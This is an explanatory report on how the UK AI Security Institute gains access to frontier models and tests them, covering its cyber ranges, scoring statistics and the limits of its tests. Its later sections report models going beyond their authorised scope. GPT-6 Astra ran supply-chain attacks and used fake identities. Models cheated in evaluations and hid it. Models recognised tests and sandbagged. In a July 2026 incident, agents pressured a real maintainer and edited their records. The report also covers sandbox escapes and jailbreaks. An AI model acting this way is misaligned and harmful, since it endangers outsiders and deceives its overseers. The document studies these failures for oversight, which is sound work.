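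CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that partner lists would need government approval. A White House official disputed this, saying that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily, as The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* recounts. Both accounts may be right in a sense, because the order does not require companies to cooperate, but a company that refuses has to consider what else the government could do to it.

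### Britain loses and regains access

The companies that matter most to UK AISI are American, and in autumn 2026 its voluntary arrangements with them partly broke down.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. UK AISI did not get to test it beforehand, although American testers did. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". But UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so it had not lost access to every American developer's unreleased models.

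Anthropic's reason for withholding the model is less clear. British officials told the Financial Times that the decision was a sign of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Butcher attributes it to a White House order. This is doubtful because the reports of White House intervention came more than three weeks after the launch and concerned newer models.

Those reports began on 24 September, when Politico wrote that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico's unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior US official defended it as existing policy for every new frontier model from an American company. Neither company answered ITPro's request for confirmation. Two days before the report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus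 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so any delay to British testing could easily have lasted past a launch.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary, the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

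Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that access returned after 17 days. This matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption may have been longer or shorter, because neither government has published the start and end dates.

On 12 October, Narayan publicly confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported. That was the only model he named, and Google was not part of the reported White House request. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, and Narayan did not either. But he credited "the conversations we've had" for his confidence that testing would continue, which suggests that there had been a problem to solve. He added that a country that relies on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence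 of any outcome".

On 1 December, UK AISI published its cyber tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish news report. This was better evidence that early access had recovered, at least for one major OpenAI model.

### Voluntary or compelled access

Voluntary agreements are quick to set up. Britain and the US began testing models without waiting for new laws, and CAISI says it drafted its agreements to adapt to rapid changes in AI. A body that compels access must make a formal request and may have to defend it in court, while the company moves on to its next model. However, voluntary access is quick only while everyone is willing. If Britain's interruption did last 17 days, it was more than half as long as the American order allows for a full review.

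A better argument for the voluntary approach is that it encourages candour. Developers have often given CAISI models without safeguards, knowing that it can't fine them for what it finds. RUSI reports that they are more reluctant to give access to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. A law that makes a company hand over a model can't easily make its engineers point out what the testers have overlooked. Good testers can make up for some of this, especially if they have access to the model's reasoning or the company's records, but they would probably still learn less than if the developer helped them.

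A company that cooperates by choice can hold back the models that most need outside testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners because it was so sensitive, and Britain did not get to test it. UK AISI could only ask again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation would change that.

Parliament could make pre-release testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. A company might then delay its British launch or skip the country, so such a law would work better in a large market such as the EU. The threat would still give the institute more bargaining power, and it could still negotiate most of its access informally. Some developers might not oppose the idea. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that governments should be able to block a model if outside assessors find unacceptable risks, as long as the law protects companies from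 political favouritism. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein contrasts this proposal with the June export order, which he criticises for having no clear standards.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should rely less on early access. For example, it could help private testing firms become trusted suppliers and do more research on ways to verify what AI systems do. RUSI also warns against treating pre-release access as inherently better, since tests before launch show only part of how a model will perform in real use. Relying less on early access is a sensible precaution, but the alternatives don't replace it. A test after release can't prevent harm that has already happened, and UK AISI would still need the developer's permission to test a closed model without its safeguards.

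A British law would also offer limited protection against the US government. The June directive covered every foreign national, so as worded it would have shut out British government testers too. If Washington issued a similar order before a launch, the developer could not obey both governments and would probably keep the model out of Britain. The Commission could face the same conflict when it uses its powers under the AI Act. But in September the White House reportedly made a request, not an order, and a company with a legal duty to let Britain test its models would have had a good reason to refuse it.

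## How a government evaluation is carried out

UK AISI has described its testing in enough detail for outsiders to follow an evaluation from start to finish. Its staff choose a threat, turn it into tasks, measure how well people do on them and get the model to perform as well as it can. Then they run the test several times, score the runs and report the results. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, is a good example because UK AISI has tested many models on it.

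### From a threat to a task

Testers first decide who might misuse a model, what harm that person wants to do, and which step currently stops them. In the test The Last Ones, the attacker already has access to a company's network and wants to steal data from a protected internal database. Sustaining the attack is the difficult step. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that real attackers have to link dozens of steps across many computers, which takes human experts hours, days or weeks.

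UK AISI's earlier tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute began by adapting public challenges but found them too simple and unrealistic for advanced models. It then started building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks designed around particular risks. It still uses short tasks to test single skills, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

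The network in The Last Ones has about 20 computers in four sections, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it reaches the database.

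The designers' simplifications limit what a success can prove. The model starts inside the network, so the test can't show whether it could have broken in. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in April 2026, UK AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access.

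### Measuring people first

To interpret a model's score, testers need to know how people do on the same tasks. UK AISI sorts its short cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need, from a technically minded novice to an expert with at least ten years in the field. It also gives each task a length, based on how long an expert would take. Staff timed experts on more than a third of the tasks, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

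UK AISI's 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is also an estimate. Mythos Preview finished the attack, but the same work could take a person more or less than 20 hours.

Experts answer the same chemistry and biology questions as the models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with doctorates or comparable experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model that scored 50% would have beaten the experts on both sets, but its score would seem mediocre without this comparison.

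If the worry is that a model could help someone with no training, testers need an experiment that measures how much better novices do with the model than without it, rather than a comparison with experts. UK AISI has run such an experiment in biology.

### Drawing out the model's ability

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers set it up poorly. Elicitation is meant to rule out the second explanation. Testers get a version of the model without safeguards and give it tools and a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results.

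An agent's performance depends partly on its scaffold, which is the instructions, tools and structure built around the model. In one experiment, UK AISI staff spent two weeks improving an agent's scaffold without changing the model, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computing budget that an unoptimised one used.

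Testers measure that budget in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Runs of The Last Ones can use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so UK AISI expects it would have done better with a larger budget.

UK AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't retrain them, doesn't give them as much computing power as they could use, and doesn't build a scaffold for every model. A well-funded attacker could get more out of the same model. The results are therefore closer to a minimum for what the model can do without safeguards than to an estimate of what ordinary customers can do with safeguards in place.

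### How Inspect represents a test

UK AISI runs evaluations with Inspect, a software framework that it made freely available in spring 2024. Inspect divides a test into parts that testers can change separately. The table shows how these parts apply to a set of biology questions and to a cyber range.

| Part of Inspect | What it contains | Biology questions | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The tasks, with correct answers where they exist | Several hundred questions with reference answers | One objective, such as stealing the data |
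| Solver | The procedure by which the model works on a task | A prompt asking for an answer | An agent that repeatedly reasons, issues a command and reads the result |
| Sandbox | Isolated computers on which the model's commands run | Usually not needed | The attacker's machine and the simulated network |
| Scorer | The rule that turns the outcome into a score | Another model compares the answer with the reference | A count of the steps or milestones the agent reached |

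This division makes comparisons easier. Testers can change only the model, so that the difference in scores reflects the model, or change only the solver to learn how much the scaffold matters. They can also set the number of repeats and a token limit, and Inspect saves a log of each run.

The sandbox is meant to keep an agent's attacks away from real systems, but it has to be configured correctly to do so. During one UK AISI cyber test, agents took action against real people and organisations.

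### Repeating, scoring and reporting

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so for most results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI gave each model ten attempts at each task. It calculated the success rate for each task, then averaged those rates. It calculated the standard error of that average by dividing the standard deviation of the task rates by the square root of the number of tasks. For example, if a test had 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be 0.08, and the average would be uncertain by about two standard errors, or 16 percentage points, in either direction.

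Long runs cost money, so UK AISI has released a tool called optstop. According to UK AISI's blog, it stops running tasks once their estimates are precise enough and spends the budget on those whose results are still uncertain.

Scoring is simple when the model has to find a flag, because the software only has to compare the model's answer with the flag. A request for laboratory instructions has no single right answer, so UK AISI uses other language models to grade the response against a list of criteria. These graders can be wrong, and the institute has developed a statistical method for checking them.

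For a cyber range, testers also count partial progress. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never completed all 32. If UK AISI had counted only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that got stuck at the first step. Staff also examine transcripts of the runs, because a score alone can't show whether a model solved a task the way they intended.

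UK AISI publishes some results by model, as it did for Mythos Preview. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it combined results to show trends and didn't name the models. It also withholds details of its most dangerous tasks, so outsiders can't repeat those tests exactly.

### What ten runs can show

In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, UK AISI reported that a later version of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts per version, the difference could easily be due to chance.

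A 95% confidence interval shows how much. The Wilson interval suits small samples like these. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, the numerator is 0.492 ± 0.343 and the denominator is 1.384, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%.

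The intervals overlap between 31% and 60%. Both checkpoints could have had a true success rate of 45%, with the first scoring below it by chance and the second above it. Fisher's exact test, which compares two small samples directly, gives a p-value of 0.37. If the checkpoints had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The counts alone therefore don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better at this attack.

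The results don't show that the two checkpoints were equally good, either. The 95% interval for the difference in their success rates runs from about 12 percentage points in favour of the older checkpoint to 60 in favour of the newer one. With 100 runs each and the same success rates, the separate intervals would be about 22–40% and 50–69%, and the improvement would be clear.

The newer checkpoint's results on UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, make an improvement more likely. It was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the section that covers ordinary office computing.

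An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so a model can be dangerous even if its success rate is low. If each attempt is independent and has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%. At 11%, the bottom of the April interval, it is still 44%. The Last Ones has no defenders, though, and real ones might notice the first failed attempt and fix the weakness.

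### Time horizons

UK AISI tracks progress across many models using a method developed by METR, one of the private assessors. The method estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. Testers fit a curve to the model's success rates on short and long tasks, then find the length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate.

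In UK AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. This means the model would be expected to succeed four times out of five at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the ones in the test. The 16 minutes is the expert's time, not the model's. Performance also varies a lot from task to task, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

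If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for cyber tasks, which means the horizon would almost triple in a year. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which means the horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year.

This revision may be partly due to the period covered. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when models that write out their reasoning appeared, while the earlier trend in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* goes back to 2023. However, the February estimate does not depend on any single model, since leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

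Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. UK AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable with those of older models, so both might have done better with a normal limit.

UK AISI could no longer measure the models' time horizons precisely, because its longest task was only 12 hours and the models hardly ever failed. The results are good evidence that the models exceeded the trend, but don't show by how much or whether progress has permanently accelerated.

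Open models are fairly close behind closed ones. In tests published in summer 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges, which put it four to seven months behind the frontier. An institute that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore have only a few months before an open model offers a similar ability without the developer's safeguards.

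### A harder network

UK AISI warned in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It built a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The new range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and much better security than The Last Ones. The designers didn't plant a route through it, so they didn't know in advance whether an attack was possible.

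GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With so few runs, the success rates are still somewhat uncertain, with Wilson intervals of about 76–100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 74–100% for GPT-6 Astra.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed at the test. The fastest run took the five hours in the headline and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models always finished, but the newer one was much faster and cheaper.

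A mistake in the network's set-up made the attack easier than UK AISI had planned. The models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers on the network's edge. The testers had also switched off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to alerts.

UK AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. This is reasonable if it refers to the network as tested, since a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve the models' performance. But the results aren't a minimum for the network that UK AISI meant to build, because nobody knows how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

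Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-secured organisation. He also pointed out that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. A real network would also have cloud services, users and old equipment, any of which could make an attack easier or harder.

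### An experiment with novices

In biology, UK AISI has tested whether models help people without scientific training. It asked non-experts to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for viral recovery, which is the production of live virus from genetic material. One group could use frontier models, and the other could use only the internet. UK AISI judges protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means at least one essential part is missing. To check the scale, it had some protocols tested in a laboratory.

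People with access to a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This effect is large, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance because the whole interval is far above 1.

Odds compare successes with failures, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, this odds ratio would mean that about 54% of the group with models had done so. If the internet group's rate had been 5%, the other group's would have been about 20%, which would probably be less alarming.

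A novice with a written protocol would still have to get the materials, do the work by hand and notice when something had gone wrong. UK AISI says that in other studies, novices with access to a model completed difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weaker evidence that the model helped, because more motivated or capable participants may also have used it more.

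The *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes results from several other fields. They cover only models released by October 2025, so they show how quickly models were improving but understate what the newest models can do.

| Field | Test | Earlier result | Best result by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Open-ended questions (experts scored 38%) | Below the experts in 2022 | Up to 60% above the experts' score, or about 61% |
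| Biology | Solving problems in experiments (experts scored 44%) | First model passed the experts in mid-2024 | Almost 90% above the experts' score, or about 83% |
| Cyber | Tasks for someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% |
| Software | Tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Loss of control | 11 simplified tasks needed for a model to copy itself | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% |

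The last row concerns skills a model would need to spread across the internet on its own. The leading models were better at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, than at the later ones, such as keeping their copies running. UK AISI found no evidence that models tried to copy themselves unprompted. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts for cases of models deliberately doing badly in a test and found none, but it acknowledged its methods could have missed some.

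Other studies looked at how chatbots affect their users. UK AISI found that larger models were better at changing people's political views, and that techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But when it compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot to people who used internet search, both groups learned almost the same amount. A persuasive model can mislead people if someone designs it to, even if ordinary use does no more harm than a search engine.

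### Attacks that nobody asked for

In the cyber ranges, testers tell the model to attack. But in a propensity test published on 28 September 2026, UK AISI examined whether OpenAI's models would carry out attacks that their instructions did not allow. The models took part in a simulated security test that covered only certain systems. UK AISI checked whether they went outside those limits to attack the software supply chain by planting harmful code in software that other people rely on.

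Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The percentages match 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs. If UK AISI ran each model 48 times, the Wilson intervals would be about 18–43% for Astra and 2–17% for Sol, and the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

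Ambiguous instructions might explain some of the attacks, so UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have prevented some of these attacks by refusing permission, but a company that leaves an agent to work alone may not have anyone available to do this.

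OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

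Both sets of results could be correct. OpenAI based its test of authorised targets on the Hugging Face incident, while UK AISI's simulation gave Astra a different way to overstep its limits. A model can get better at avoiding one kind of misconduct without improving on others. Together, the tests suggest that a propensity score measures how a model behaves in a particular situation and is a poor guide to its general behaviour. UK AISI's result is probably more relevant to a company that wants to let Astra work on open-source software.

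The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which UK AISI considers the main limitation of its test. The measured attack rate could be too high if Astra treated the exercise as a game without victims, or too low if it suspected that someone was checking its behaviour. UK AISI thinks Astra could attempt similar attacks outside a simulation, but the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often it would. The testers had also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity.

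### How long safeguards last

UK AISI tests a model's safeguards by measuring how much expert time it takes to defeat them. It looks for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to comply with many different harmful requests. By the end of 2025, it had found one for every system it had tested.

UK AISI reported a roughly fortyfold increase in the time experts needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse. In tests of two models released six months apart, they needed 10 minutes for the first and more than 7 hours for the second. The comparison covers only two models, and the times depend on the testers' skill and luck, so it is better evidence that strong safeguards are possible than that safeguards in general are improving at that rate.

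Other results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* support this cautious reading. Simple attacks still worked on some new models. Protection was usually stronger against biological misuse than against other kinds, and open models remained especially hard to protect. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. UK AISI thinks the developer's effort matters more than capability.

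The time experts take to find a successful attack is also an incomplete measure of danger. A novice would probably take much longer than UK AISI's specialists, but someone who learned the attack from an expert might need very little time. And a model that complies with a harmful request can still give a wrong or useless answer.

In 2026, UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified serious cyber jailbreaks. UK AISI could not properly check that version, so its six-hour result applies to safeguards OpenAI had since changed.

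## Where the tests fall short

### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

A model that completes a cyber-attack in a test can do at least that much, but one that fails might succeed with different tools or instructions, or a larger computing budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats a demonstrated ability as a lower bound on what the model can do. It adds that even a success is a poor guide to how the model will perform in a different setting.

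A model can get a misleadingly low score by chance. Suppose it has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It would fail all ten runs of a test about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the testers would record a score of zero. A criminal who made 50 attempts with it would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

More runs would make the results more precise, but they wouldn't fix under-elicitation, which is the testers' failure to draw out an ability the model has. A thousand runs with a bad scaffold could still underestimate what the model can do with a better one.

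Small computing budgets are a well-documented reason that tests fall short. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits changed how capable agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. A government that tracks progress with a fixed limit could therefore misjudge the rate of improvement as well as individual models.

Tests of a model working alone also leave out human help, though a real attacker could step in whenever the model got stuck. UK AISI thought that human steering could improve the results on its Zero Energy range, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, according to Help Net Security.

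Testers can reduce under-elicitation by running a model with several different amounts of computing power and publishing all the scores. If the score is still rising at the largest amount, they haven't found the model's limit. A low score is more reassuring if the testers removed the safeguards, spent weeks on the scaffold and saw no improvement from extra computing power. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out.

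### When models outgrow a test

In May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which researchers call saturation. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, success rates would have been too high for the institute to calculate time horizons reliably.

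A high score on a saturated test is still good evidence that a model is capable, but testers can no longer use the test to tell which of two models is better or how much the next one has improved.

The obvious remedy is a harder test, but harder tests take time to build. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy range, and models solved it the first time the institute used it, The Straits Times reports. UK AISI estimated in February that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, they slightly more than double in the time it took to build Zero Energy. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute has built a series of harder ranges since April, but Zero Energy was the hardest of them.

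Testers can still distinguish between models that always succeed by comparing their time and cost, which differed for the two Astra models on Zero Energy. They could also add defenders to an existing range, making it harder and more realistic without building a new network.

### Scores that cheating can inflate

A model can also score too high by cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking the rules of a task, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked the computer they were running on or probed the testing software for the answer.

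Every model that UK AISI checked for cheating tried it in some runs without being prompted. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because the institute used another language model to find the attempts and it may have missed some. More capable models didn't cheat more often, so UK AISI thinks that how a developer trains a model matters more than how capable it is.

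Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

UK AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before the institute publishes capability results, and as far as they know, no undetected cheating has inflated a published score. This is hard to prove, since reviewers would not have noticed successful cheating. Reading transcripts is also slow, and UK AISI warns that pressure to keep up with faster releases could leave outside testers without enough time for it.

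### Models that recognise a test

If a model recognises a propensity test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

In an experiment that UK AISI reported in April 2026, staff put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still worked out which organisation was running it, who one of its operators was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place. An agent that knows it is running on UK AISI's computers has good reason to suspect that its targets are fake. But this was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often models recognise a test, and it doesn't show that recognising one changes what they do.

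A simple formula shows how much this could distort a result. If a model suspects a test in a share s of runs, the misbehaviour rate that testers measure is:

measured rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of all test runs, suspects a test in 80% of them, and always behaves well when suspicious. It then misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it suspects nothing, five times the measured rate. Tests can also overstate misbehavior if a model breaks rules more freely because it thinks nobody will get hurt.

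That second possibility has already caused trouble outside the laboratory. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test of an OpenAI model in which a fictional target's name happened to match a real web address. The model had been told it had no internet access, but it did, and it attacked the real site believing it was still in the exercise. Telling a model that everything is simulated may therefore make it less careful.

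Testers can remove clues and make their simulations more realistic, although OpenClaw got past UK AISI's first attempt at this. They can also look for signs of suspicion in a model's reasoning, but this probably misses many cases, given how often models left cheating out of their reasoning. UK AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test. The most direct check is to observe the model in real use, but by then it may be able to do real damage.

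### Simulated targets and short testing windows

UK AISI said in May that its results did not show how models would perform against defended company systems. Zero Energy did not show this either, because nobody was defending the network. The models only had to recover one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), whereas a real intruder might also need to stay hidden for weeks, find the valuable files and get them out.

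UK AISI could put a security team on the network to see whether a model can evade the defenders, but people are expensive and would respond differently from run to run. Automated defenders would make the runs easier to compare, though a human team might still catch a model that evaded them.

Many safeguard tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic criticised this approach in a paper of 13 November 2026, because a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model might refuse a dangerous question at first, then answer it after the user gradually changes the context. Tests with multi-turn conversations can find such failures, but there are far more possible conversations than single questions.

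Some behaviour appears only after long use, and testers may not have enough time to see it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic carried out before its staff began using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, when the company monitored the model's internal use. Even a single run can last longer than 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours.

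The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that developers should release models in stages, monitor them in use and regularly renew permission for that use. This would catch problems that take weeks to appear. However, the developer holds the monitoring data, so a government institute would have to negotiate for it, as it does for early access. Staged release also doesn't work for open models, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

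### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI usually gave agents internet access in its cyber tests so that they could download the tools a real attacker would use. In July 2026, some agents used that access to target real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which staff used seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

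Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would overstep elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left behind.

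In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to persuade other people to run harmful files. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, although it said some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances.

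On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. But the agents had taken their first unsanctioned actions on 25 July, so they had been acting on the internet for up to three days before anyone noticed.

The institute's test setup made this easier. The developers' cyber filters were off, and the agents had no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made it appear to the agent that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. But agents sometimes did the same thing when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior.

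UK AISI had already seen a warning sign in an earlier test, which a mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. UK AISI reported this in its findings on cheating, published on 21 July, a week before the alert. After the test, it tightened its security but continued to allow open internet access in its cyber ranges. It has since acknowledged that it did not reconsider this risk quickly enough as models improved.

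This case seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off developers' new models, although the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were. A government institute reported its own mistake, and it says GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its rules. It is less clear whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. UK AISI called the evidence on this mixed in its first account, and in October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

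### Similar incidents at developers

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents of their own that summer. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test and reached Hugging Face. In Anthropic's case, the testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

Anthropic's first review covered more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, The Indian Express reported. In a wider search, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The search found four incidents and no others as severe. The result is useful, but Anthropic relied on one of its own models to detect misconduct by others.

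All four incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner. Irregular, which builds cyber tests for several developers, said its customers' public disclosures came from one fault in one test scenario. A mistake at a shared supplier can therefore affect several companies. SC Media's commentary proposes that testers record the exact configuration used for every run, so they can tell clients which results a fault affected. Government institutes would benefit from the same rule, especially when they buy tests from companies that also supply the developers.

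### The pause and the new controls

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. It also began checking past tests for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It asked METR for an independent review, and Eastern Eye reports that the institute notified Britain's data protection regulator.

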